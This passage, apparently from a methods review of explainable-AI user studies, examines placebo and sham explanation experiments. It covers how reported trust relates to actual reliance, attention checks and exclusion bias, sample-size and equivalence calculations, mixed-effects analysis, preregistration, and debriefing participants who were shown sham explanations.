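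Fok and Weld's main objection is to judging reliance by its outcome. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed the AI both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, although nothing could have distinguished the two beforehand. Similarly, an unsure person who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. Fok and Weld propose calling reliance appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the person, given what the person knew. Guo and colleagues make this idea precise using a rational decision-maker.

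The objection is serious for individual decisions but less so for comparisons between groups. If a researcher assigns people at random and gives every group the same cases, each group faces the same unlucky outcomes, so a difference in relative self-reliance can still show that one kind of explanation helped people resist bad advice. The ratios mislead when a researcher treats 100% as attainable or blames users for errors that nobody could have foreseen.

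Luck may affect reliance scores more as researchers turn to language models. For open-ended answers, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether users achieve their goals, sometimes days or weeks later. By their definition, someone who relies on a chatbot's advice and doesn't get the desired result has over-relied. This lets researchers measure reliance where there is no answer key, but it also means that someone who relies on good career advice and still has their application rejected counts as having over-relied.

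Where the task allows it, researchers can avoid much of this problem by setting the probability that the AI is right. Srinivasan and Thomason simulated an AI that displayed a confidence between 50% and 95% for each answer and was right with exactly that probability. People answering the study's two-option science questions alone were right 67% of the time. A researcher can therefore classify switching to an answer the AI gave with 90% confidence as reasonable for a typical participant, without knowing whether that answer was right.

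## Comparing what users say about trust with what they do

Asking people whether they trust an AI takes a minute or two, while measuring their reliance on it takes many decisions per person and usually an answer key. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. But in studies of explanations, trust ratings and decisions sometimes don't change together, so a researcher who collects only ratings may conclude that an explanation affected decisions when it didn't, or miss a real effect on them.

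### How researchers ask about trust and satisfaction

The shortest trust scales have one or two questions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes one by Adams and colleagues whose only questions are whether users trust the machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Longer questionnaires divide trust into parts. The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, which Madsen and Gregor published in 2000, covers how reliable, competent and understandable the system seems, as well as users' faith in it and personal attachment to it. People rate their agreement with statements such as "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" and "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." The second statement is almost a question about reliance, so a researcher can compare a person's answer with what that person did when unsure.

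Satisfaction scales usually ask about the explanation instead of the AI. The best known is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale from *Metrics for Explainable AI*, which asks, for example, whether the explanation is detailed enough. Its creators checked the questions with a content validity ratio, for which judges decide whether each question is essential:

content validity ratio = (judges who call it essential − half of all judges) / half of all judges

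If 15 of 20 judges call a question essential, the ratio is (15 − 10)/10, or 0.5. A high ratio means that the judges think the question belongs in a satisfaction scale, not that satisfied users have understood anything.

Trust scales have a similar weakness. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI*, those that researchers have analysed statistically tend to be reliable, meaning they give consistent results. But a scale can consistently measure the wrong thing. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* notes that some questionnaires measure reasons to trust a system, namely its capability and benevolence, rather than trust itself. Researchers have borrowed many of these questionnaires from work on trust between people or trust in robots. They often reword the questionnaires but rarely test the new versions, even though rewording can change what a questionnaire measures. The paper reports that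 no trust questionnaire was known to have been validated for AI, a gap it set out to fill.

In placebo tests, people who saw no explanation can't rate one, so a scale about explanations can measure the content effect but not the presence effect. Measuring both requires questions that every group can answer, such as ones about the AI or the task.

### When ratings and choices rise together

In the nutrition study by Eiband and colleagues, people who saw explanations reported more trust in the AI and followed it more. The lab study split 30 people with an IT background into three groups of 10. Each person used a mock-up of a phone app, with simulated recommendations, to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg in three months. The mother liked salad least and wanted something else "as long as it does not affect the result too much". For lunch, the app recommended a salad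 and offered two alternatives.

The real explanations mentioned what the app supposedly worked out from the mother's details, such as her minimum calorie intake. The placebic ones said, for example, that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Participants then rated statements about the app from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Number of people, out of 10 | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
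|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt that they understood how the app processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues only describe these results, because the groups were too small for much further analysis. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the gap in trust between no explanation and placebic explanations is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .005), but the gap in salads could be (p ≈ .09). The study also can't show that placebic and real explanations produce equal trust. Twice as many people agreed strongly after real explanations, and with ten people per group, that difference could be chance or a substantial effect of the explanations' content.

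A bigger problem is that both kinds of explanation included a promise of the "best result" if users chose the recommended meal. The reason given in the placebic version was that the algorithm had calculated it. Participants were supposed to avoid salad unless avoiding it affected the result, so the promise was directly relevant to their choice. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. Three others knew of the promised benefit but put her tastes first. The no-explanation group never saw the promise, and all ten said they had avoided the salad because she disliked it.

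So the empty reason may have had little to do with the placebic group's four salads. The promise could also have raised the trust ratings, because it is a claim about the recommendation's quality.

Trust ratings and behaviour can also change together when users have more substantial information than an explanation. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected both how much people said they trusted it and how willing they were to follow its predictions.

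### Higher ratings without more switching

Spillner and colleagues found higher reported trust without any increase in reliance. In their Eurovision study, 80 people each judged ten songs, with advice that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw bogus explanations. On average, participants in both groups switched their answers 8% of the time. Ten of the 40 people without explanations switched at least once, compared with 7 of the 40 with explanations. People with explanations were also more doubtful that the AI could predict the next contest's winner.

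Yet the group with explanations had a higher median score on the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, −0.22 compared with −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Spillner and colleagues had shortened the questionnaire, removing the sections on understandability and personal attachment, along with three other statements. They concluded that what people said about trust did not match how they acted.

This is weak evidence of a mismatch. A difference of three switchers is well within chance, and both trust scores were negative, so neither group reported much trust. The two measures also cover different sets of people: all 80 participants made the decisions, but only 31 completed the trust questionnaire. Of the ten people without explanations who switched, only one completed it. If switchers tend to trust the AI more, the absence of the other nine would lower that group's trust score, which could create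 the mismatch by itself. The study also had no real-explanation group, so it compares bogus explanations only with none.

Participants' comments suggest that someone can find an explanation plausible and still doubt the prediction. Of the 23 people who said how plausible they found the explanations, ten called them at least somewhat plausible, and another five called them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to judge a song. Finding an explanation plausible might raise a person's trust rating without making them any more likely to switch.

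### Behaviour that changes when ratings do not

Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022), in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, found the opposite pattern among 37 Belgian teenagers using a mathematics website. After a student solved each of five exercises, the site recommended three more. One group saw real explanations, which gave an estimate of how many attempts the student would need and the number of attempts other students had needed. A second group saw a placebo explanation stating that the site's algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and a third group saw no explanation.

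The students' average score on a set of trust questions was higher with real explanations than with placebo ones (p = .013) or none (p = .014), and the placebo and no-explanation groups did not differ significantly. But students accepted more recommendations with either placebo (p = .039) or real explanations (p = .007) than with none. The ratings therefore showed a content effect but no clear presence effect, while behaviour showed a presence effect that a study using only ratings would have missed.

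Accepting a recommendation took these students very little effort, and they most often clicked the first one. Students who declined went to a list that labelled exercises as easy, average or hard. Ooge and colleagues suspect that students without explanations chose from the list because they saw these labels as a kind of explanation. The placebo may therefore have made students less curious about the alternatives without making them trust the site more.

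The wording of the trust questions also mattered. On a single question about trust in the recommendations, real explanations did not score significantly higher than no explanations (p = .137). The paper also reports p = .937 for real against placebo explanations on this question, which is hard to reconcile with its other comparisons. The test may have been run in the wrong direction, in which case the correct figure would be about .07. The longer trust score included a question about the site's transparency, which showed the largest gain from real explanations over none. Students' answers to the transparency question were almost unrelated to their answers to the single trust question. A student who noticed that the site gave reasons could therefore raise the longer score without trusting the recommendations more, although ratings of the site's competence also rose.

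In a larger study, explanations made people follow wrong advice more closely without changing their trust ratings. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to read six CVs and rate each applicant's suitability for a job from 0 to 100. Each CV came with an AI's score, which was accurate for three CVs and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw bar charts showing how features such as work experience and English skills had affected the score.

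When the AI's score was too low, people who saw the charts stayed closer to it than people who did not (p = .003). When the score was accurate, the charts made no significant difference. Reported trust and ratings of the AI's competence barely varied with whether people had seen the charts (the correlation for trust was −.04). The ratings alone would not have shown that the explanations increased over-reliance.

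However, individuals who reported more trust tended to stay closer to the AI's scores, with a correlation of −.52 between reported trust and distance from the score. Such a correlation suggests that a questionnaire measures something relevant to decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the questionnaire will detect the effect of an explanation. Trusting people may generally follow an AI more, while a chart moves both trusting and distrustful people a few points towards the AI's number.

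Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that simply having explanations available may have convinced people. They had no sham group to test this, and the content of the explanations could also have been responsible. The charts for the inaccurate scores were biased in the same direction as the scores, so they gave people specific but wrong reasons to think less of an applicant.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) included a sham group. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing an AI's answers. For some, the tweets also had the four words that had most influenced the AI highlighted. The sham group saw four random words highlighted, and a third group saw no highlights. The researchers tested AIs of different accuracy and analysed answers from 286 people. The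 table shows the results for two of the AIs, with trust averaged over a 19-item questionnaire.

| | Reported trust (1 to 5) | Changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one | Changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **97% accurate AI** | | | |
| No explanation | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
| Random highlights | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| Real highlights | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| **76% accurate AI** | | | |
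| No explanation | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |
| Random highlights | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| Real highlights | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |

With the more accurate AI, people without explanations reported the most trust but were the least likely to follow its wrong answer. Papenmeier and colleagues treat following a wrong answer as a sign of trust, so they see a conflict between the two measures. But this AI was wrong about only one tweet, so each participant had only one chance to follow a mistake. With roughly 32 people in each group, the rates of 36% and 6% represent at most about 11 people and about 2 people. The researchers call their behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

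With the less accurate AI, whether reported trust matched behaviour depended on which behaviour was measured. Random highlights lowered reported trust from 2.6 to 2.2 but barely changed the share of people who followed the AI's mistakes, which looks like another mismatch. However, they also made people less likely to accept the AI's correct answers (19% compared with 33%), as we would expect if people trusted it less. Researchers should therefore compare trust ratings with reliance on both right and wrong advice before concluding that people's words and actions differ.

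### When trust and satisfaction do not track performance

Some results show a gap between trust and accuracy that can look like a gap between trust and reliance. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of pictured meals exceeded a certain percentage. Their simulated AI was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals. Each person in the explanation group saw both kinds.

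Explanations raised both reported trust (from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5) and accuracy (from 68% to 74%) compared with no explanation. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals (3.68 compared with 3.44), but when the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer less often with ingredient lists (48%) than with similar meals (63%).

Buçinca and colleagues correctly conclude that reported trust may not predict performance, but in this case the explanation people trusted more, a list of ingredients, also led them to follow the AI more. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. People therefore agreed with the AI's mistakes 52% of the time when it listed ingredients and 37% when it showed similar meals. They also agreed slightly more often with its correct answers when it listed ingredients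 (81% compared with 78%).

The chess and pension studies, both by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), show a gap between satisfaction and learning. Neither measured trust or reliance. People practised a task with or without explanations, took a test without help, and then rated three statements each about the practice, the AI agent and the explanatory power of the agent's comments.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, the chess study, people given real explanations scored higher than people given placebic ones but were not significantly more satisfied. The two groups did not differ significantly on explanatory power either (p = .213). But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they were equally satisfied, especially in a study of this size. As in the Eurovision study, the two measures also cover different sets of people. The survey results come from 96 participants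 and the test scores from 70, because the researchers excluded puzzle attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

*Beyond Satisfaction*, the pension study, provides better evidence, with 63 people in each group. On the final test, the average error in the claiming age was 2.52 years after real explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. The researchers also tested whether the average ratings after real and placebic explanations were within half a point of each other on the seven-point scale. The ratings of satisfaction with the agent were, though the result was only just significant at the .05 level (p = .048).

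That finding covers only three statements: "I enjoyed the AI agent", one about enjoying the collaboration, and one about satisfaction with the agent's explanations. People can enjoy an agent without learning from it. For satisfaction with the practice and for explanatory power, the study found neither a significant difference between real and placebic explanations nor good evidence that the ratings were equal. The results are therefore too narrow to show that users can't tell good explanations from empty ones.

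People who learned more, as measured by smaller errors on the test, gave higher ratings to the practice (r = −.39) and to the explanations' power (r = −.32), but not to the agent (r = −.07). They saw their errors and bonus payments during the test and filled in the survey afterwards, so the higher ratings may reflect satisfaction with a good bonus rather than an ability to recognise a useful explanation. Asking for the ratings before the test would avoid this ambiguity.

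### Why ratings and behaviour can differ

Trust is only one influence on reliance. Suppose a sham explanation raises a loan officer's estimate of the AI's accuracy from 60% to 70%. An officer who is 65% sure of a decision would now switch when the AI disagrees, but one who is 80% sure would still keep it, so among officers that confident, reported trust rises while the switch rate stays the same. If so, the gap between reported trust and behavior should shrink when cases are hard and people doubt their first answers. The Eurovision study gives weak evidence for this, since people who took longer over their first answers, presumably because they were less sure, switched more often.

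People may also rely on AI they distrust because it is convenient. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help, for fear of seeming incompetent. The students distrusted AI but relied on it heavily, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". These are the students' own accounts of their habits, and the researchers did not observe their behaviour. Convenience is also better at explaining why people use AI they distrust in everyday life. It can't easily explain a gap between trust and reliance in a randomised experiment, where the AI is equally available to every group.

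Another possibility is that people reward the system for seeming to make an effort. *Beyond Satisfaction* predicted that both placebic and real explanations would satisfy users because they might see any explanation as an attempt to be clear. Such courtesy should affect ratings more than decisions, since users can lose a bonus by following bad advice but not by giving a polite rating. This would fit the Eurovision results, but other evidence supports it less. In the pension study, placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did. On the mathematics website, the placebo group gave the site the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity, and many of those students noticed that the explanation was empty.

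People may extend this courtesy mainly to other people. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a study by Bingjie Liu (2021) in which placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when participants thought they came from a human, but not from a machine. If that holds generally, sham explanations from an AI that writes like a person might raise ratings more than random highlights would. A researcher could test this by asking participants to rate separately how hard the system tried to be clear and how often its advice is right. If courtesy explains the higher ratings, it should raise the first more than the second.

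Poor scales could produce some of the gaps on their own. If a "trust" score includes questions about transparency, an explanation can raise it without changing anyone's opinion of the advice. Random error in the measures is a different problem, because it hides relationships that exist:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of behaviour)

Reliability runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Suppose the true correlation between trust and switching is 0.6. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 but the switch rate has a reliability of only 0.3, because each person disagreed with the AI just a few times, the observed correlation will be about 0.29. A weak correlation may therefore mean that people made too few relevant decisions. But if an explanation repeatedly raises ratings and lowers reliance, random error can't be the reason, because it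 doesn't consistently push group averages in opposite directions.

People may also think more carefully when they fill in a questionnaire than when they make decisions, as Papenmeier and colleagues suggest. The meal study by Buçinca and colleagues gives this idea some support. When people made their own decisions about the meals, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. When other participants had to predict the AI's answers, and so had to study its explanations, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. Of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud, 8 also preferred the AI that showed similar meals. If studying explanations can reverse people's preferences, a questionnaire that prompts reflection may not capture what they thought of the AI while making decisions.

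A single rating at the end also summarises many decisions. An explanation might make a loan officer follow good advice more and bad advice less, which would improve reliance but leave overall trust unchanged. Asking for a rating after every case would reveal this, because the researcher could compare trust in right and wrong advice. Hunsicker and colleagues asked after every applicant, but the ratings didn't show the effect of the charts on how people used the inaccurate scores. Asking more often may therefore not make ratings match behaviour, and it can also make participants think about trust more than they would at work. To check for this, a researcher can ask only a random half of each group after every case and see whether the other half behaves differently.

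## Running the experiment and analysing the differences

If nobody reads the explanations, real and sham ones will give the same result, however good the real ones are. If only some people read them, the content effect shrinks in proportion. Suppose real explanations raise accuracy by 10 points over shams among people who read them, but only 40% of participants do. The study will find a content effect of about 4 points. (That may still be the right figure for a developer whose users read no more than the participants did.)

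### How closely people read explanations

Spillner and colleagues ran into this problem in a 2025 study designed to compare ways of presenting explanations. On Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, people saw data about Portuguese university students, such as their grades, family background and tuition debts. They predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that struggling students could get extra help. Each participant judged 15 students in two steps, and the AI was right about 11 of them.

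The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 saw only the AI's answer, 74 also saw the most influential facts highlighted in the student's data, 63 saw a bar chart and 74 saw a long text. The second round of the study, which used the charts and texts, included the hidden instruction mentioned earlier. It told people to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, and 87% of those tested didn't follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation, though this figure probably includes the group that had no explanation to read. The researchers at first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously.

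The accuracy figures suggested otherwise. Participants were right in 65.5% of cases before seeing the advice, about as often as people in an earlier lab study, and in 72.3% afterwards. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spend longer on hard cases.

Spillner and colleagues came to doubt their hidden test, partly because they had put it in the easiest of the 15 cases. Everyone tested had already chosen the right answer in that case and the AI agreed, so participants had little reason to read on. The researchers also admit that they hid the instruction too well. Obeying it also meant giving an answer that looked wrong, so some people may have read the instruction and ignored it. The test is good evidence that most people don't read every explanation closely, but it provides little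 evidence about how they read when the AI contradicts them.

The rise in accuracy doesn't show that the explanations helped, either, because it pools all four groups, including the people who saw only the AI's answer. Anyone who copied the AI's answers would have scored 73.3%.

The texts and charts did seem to persuade people, as both significantly increased switching compared with no explanation. But among people with no experience of AI, those who saw texts switched in 76.7% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 73.3% when it was wrong, so the texts hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. The comparison is also flawed because the no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and made highlights to fit them. Those highlights were in effect bogus explanations, whereas the charts and texts came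 from a real model. Spillner and colleagues end by asking whether people respond to an explanation's presence, its format or its content. A group that saw shuffled texts would have helped to answer this.

### What to record

A hidden instruction is a poor way to measure attention, but researchers can collect better evidence:

- **Reading time.** The researcher can put the explanation behind a button and record how long it stays open. Three seconds is too short for a 200-word text, but a long time doesn't prove that anyone was reading. Comparisons between groups make sense only if the explanations are about equally long. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people took about four times as long over their final answer with a text as with no explanation, and much of that was probably just the time it takes to read.
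- **Recall of content.** After the last case, the researcher can ask which of four reasons the explanation gave. Asking earlier would warn people to read more carefully than they otherwise would.
- **Perceived informativeness.** Participants can rate how far the explanations told them why the AI gave its answers. If real explanations don't score higher than shams, people may not have noticed the difference. That is a result to report, and not a reason to discard the data.
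- **Suspicion.** At the very end, the researcher can ask what participants thought the study was about, and then whether they ever doubted that the explanations were genuine. The real group needs the same questions, because some people will doubt real explanations too.

### Excluding inattentive participants

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, warn that analysing only the people who passed a check given after the treatment (in a placebo test, the explanation) can seriously bias the results, because the treatment may affect who passes. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did this.

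Suppose half of the loan officers in every group are careful and 80% accurate, the other half are careless and 60% accurate, and explanations make no difference to anyone. Every group averages 70%. The researcher then asks officers to recall the last explanation. The sham explanation, "because the algorithm calculated it", is easy to remember, so everyone in the sham group passes, but only the careful officers in the real group do. Among those who passed, accuracy is 80% with real explanations and 70% with shams, so the researcher reports a 10-point content effect that doesn't exist.

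Equal failure rates don't rule this out, since different kinds of people may fail in each group. People can also fail a check for reasons other than inattention. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment in which participants read an article about how well nuclear and conventional weapons would destroy a target. Some failed the check because they considered a moderate gap in effectiveness to be large. They had understood the article but judged the gap differently from the researchers, and keeping them in the analysis strengthened the original study's conclusion.

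Researchers can safely exclude people who fail a check given before the treatment. Baer and colleagues turned away anyone who failed a comprehension check twice before assigning the rest to groups. The loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) required participants to pass five checks before the main task, but the last came after group assignment and a practice session, so the kind of help people received could have affected who passed.

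Checks are also imprecise. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, examine a survey with four attention checks that correlated at only 0.41 to 0.47, though all four were supposed to measure the same thing. They show how to use three checks to estimate the treatment's effect on people who would engage with it. Their method assumes that, among equally attentive people with similar backgrounds, passing one check doesn't change the chance of passing another.

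Most researchers can take the simpler approach of keeping everyone in the main analysis and separately reporting the results without participants who failed a check. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) preregistered this approach. Dropping the 53 people who failed any check, 41.4% of the sample, gave nearly identical results. The researchers also couldn't rule out a mistake in the answer key for one check, so excluding people might have removed some who had answered correctly.

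Some online participants may have a chatbot do the reading for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1%. The platform may matter a great deal. In a series of small surveys, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, but this will reveal little in a study where people only click on answers.

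### How many participants

To compare two groups' average scores, a researcher needs roughly

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of participants' scores, which measures how much the scores vary, and δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is δ.

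Suppose the standard deviation of accuracy, σ, is 17 percentage points, and real explanations raise accuracy by 15 points over no explanation but by 5.3 points over a sham. Detecting the 15-point difference takes about 20 people per group, while detecting the 5.3-point difference takes about 160. Content effects are often smaller, so a researcher who bases the sample size on earlier two-group studies, which measure the effects of presence and content together, will probably recruit too few people.

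The standard deviation is also hard to guess. Baer and colleagues assumed 0.173 when they planned their study, but the actual values in their four groups ranged from 0.125 to 0.237. At those values, detecting a 5.3-point difference would require from about 90 to over 310 people per group. Scores varied most with fully correct explanations, because some people learned to use them and others stayed near chance. A pilot study without explanations could therefore underestimate how much scores will vary among people who receive them.

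Adding cases helps less than adding officers, because more cases reduce the chance variation in each officer's score but not the differences in skill between officers. If officers are about 70% accurate and σ is 0.17 with 20 cases each, doubling the number of cases cuts the number of officers needed by only about a sixth.

Many researchers avoid guessing the effect size by using a conventional "medium" effect, f = 0.25. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used this value and arrived at 53 people per group. Suppose a placebo test has three groups of that size, and accuracy rises by equal steps from no explanation to sham to real. With a standard deviation of 17 points, f = 0.25 means each step is 5.2 points. The study would have an 80% chance of finding some difference among the three groups, but only about a 35% chance of detecting the content effect (the difference between sham and real).

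*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used the same default effect size but lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .0125 because it tested several hypotheses. In the formula above, the lower threshold raises the required number of participants by about 42%. Researchers need such a correction if they would claim success when any one of several comparisons was significant, but not if their claim requires every comparison to be significant, for example that real explanations beat both a sham and no explanation.

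Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies and found that most did not justify their sample size. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants. With 16 participants split into two equal groups and a standard deviation of 17 points, a researcher could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more.

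### Comparing real and sham explanations directly

If real explanations significantly beat no explanation and shams don't, it doesn't follow that the content matters, though researchers sometimes reason this way. Suppose three groups of 50 officers are 68% accurate with no explanation, 72.4% with a sham and 77.5% with real explanations, again with a standard deviation of 17 points. Real explanations significantly beat no explanation and shams don't, but the 5.1-point difference between real explanations and shams isn't significant either.

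| Comparison | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Real and none | 9.5 points | .005 |
| Sham and none | 4.4 points | .20 |
| Real and sham | 5.1 points | .13 |

The real explanations easily pass the significance test and the sham fails it, but the difference between them could still be due to chance. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses the same two p-values, .005 and .2, to illustrate that a very significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ only by chance. To claim a content effect, a researcher has to test the difference between real and sham explanations directly, as *Quality Without Usefulness* did for its confidence ratings.

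A researcher who wants to claim that content matters more than presence must test yet another difference:

(real − sham) − (sham − none) = real − 2 × sham + none

This combines three uncertain averages and counts one of them twice, so detecting a difference of a given size takes three times as many people per group.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof that real and sham explanations work equally well. In the example above, the 95% confidence interval for the content effect runs from −1.6 to 11.8 points, so the content might do nothing or be very useful. The mistake is common. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and the claim was almost always based on a non-significant result.

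A study can show that a difference is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. The researcher first sets a margin, say 5 points, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −5 points or lower and the other to rule out a difference of +5 points or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can treat the explanations as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

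| Real minus sham | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −1.8 to 3.8 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 3 points | 1.4 to 4.6 | 1.0 to 5.0 | There is a difference, but it is too small to matter |
| 9 points | 6.2 to 11.8 | 5.7 to 12.3 | There is a difference, and it matters |
| 5.1 points | −0.5 to 10.7 | −1.6 to 11.8 | Undecided |

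Equivalence tests need large samples. With a standard deviation of 17 points and a 5-point margin, a study needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference is zero.

A non-inferiority test checks only one direction, and about 140 people per group would be enough. For example, a company deciding whether it can replace an expensive explanation with a generic sentence only needs to show that the sentence isn't worse by more than the margin.

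Researchers must set the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they could choose one just wide enough for the test to succeed. When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough participants to detect, but this lets researchers with small samples call large differences negligible. With 100 people per group, the margin would be about 0.41 standard deviations, or 7 points here. It's better to base the margin on the consequences of mistakes, as Baer and colleagues did when they set theirs at two extra errors in 20 predictions.

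Inattention is a particular danger in equivalence tests. If participants ignore the explanations, a large enough study will find the real and sham ones equivalent, however good the real ones are. The researcher therefore needs evidence that good explanations could have made a difference. One way to get it is to include a group that receives fully correct explanations and check that it clearly outperforms the sham group.

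### Analysing repeated decisions on the same cases

If 300 officers each judge the same 20 loans, the study has 6,000 decisions but much less evidence than 6,000 independent decisions would provide. Some officers are better than others, so their decisions tend to be right or wrong together. The equivalent number of independent decisions is roughly

total decisions / (1 + (decisions per person − 1) × correlation within a person)

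With a correlation of 0.1, the 6,000 decisions provide about as much information as 2,070 independent ones. An analysis that ignored this would underestimate the standard error of a difference between groups by about 40% and produce too many significant effects.

The simplest solution is to calculate one score for each officer and compare the groups' averages. This deals with differences between people but not between cases. A mixed-effects model handles both:

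log-odds of a correct decision = baseline + effect of the explanation + the person's ability + the case's easiness

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The model estimates a separate effect for each kind of explanation, and the content effect is the effect of real explanations minus the effect of sham ones. The model also estimates how much people and cases vary, and allows for this variation when calculating the uncertainty.

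Spillner and colleagues used a model of this kind to analyse switching. They found that texts multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, but wrongly described this as making people 6.5 times as likely to switch. At the model's baseline, the odds of switching were 0.57 without an explanation, a probability of 36%, and 3.75 with a text, a probability of 79%. People were therefore about twice as likely to switch. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 2 to 22.

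Their model allowed some cases to produce more switching than others, but it assumed that an explanation had the same effect in every case. This is risky in a placebo test, because a real explanation may be very helpful for one loan and useless for another. If the content effect varies between loans with a standard deviation of 15 points, then using 20 loans gives the average a standard error of at least 15/√20, or 3.4 points, when generalising to other loans. Recruiting more officers can't reduce this. The researcher should let the content effect vary by case in the model and use more cases if possible, perhaps by giving each person a random selection from a large pool.

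Analysing only the cases where people initially disagreed with the AI can also bias the comparison between real and sham explanations. In a two-step study, people have already seen explanations for earlier cases when they give their first answer to a new one. If real explanations have taught them how the AI works, their later first answers may match the AI's more often. The real and sham groups will then disagree with the AI about different cases, so their switch rates are no longer comparable. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often each group initially disagrees. If the rates differ, final accuracy across all cases is a safer measure.

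### Preregistration

Researchers can choose among many outcomes in a placebo test, such as agreement, switching, over-reliance, accuracy, trust and satisfaction. If explanations had no effect on six independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 26%. Preregistration limits this choice because researchers publish their plan before they collect data.

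The plan should specify the main outcome, the main comparison, the sample size, any equivalence margin, the exclusion rules and the statistical model. It should also include the sham explanations or the program that generates them. Otherwise a researcher whose sham performs surprisingly well could dismiss it as a bad sham and try another. Researchers can still report patterns they didn't plan to look for if they label them as exploratory, as Spillner and colleagues did.

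### Deception, consent and debriefing

Researchers who present a sham explanation as real deceive their participants. Ethics committees generally expect them to show that a design without deception couldn't answer the question, and to tell participants the truth afterwards. An empty but true explanation, such as "because the algorithm calculated it", involves less deception than one that invents reasons.

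Participants can't consent to details they don't know, but researchers can tell them in the consent form that they are withholding some information until the end of the study. To be more open, researchers could also warn them that some explanations may not reflect how the AI works. This warning may make participants suspicious of real explanations too, so every group should get the same one, and the results may not apply to users who haven't been warned.

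At the debriefing, the researcher should say which explanations were shams and which advice was wrong, give the correct answers, and offer to delete the participant's data. Online participants who quit early won't see the final screen, so the researcher needs to message them through the recruitment platform. If pay depends on accuracy, people in the sham group may earn less solely because of their group assignment, and the researcher can top up their bonuses.

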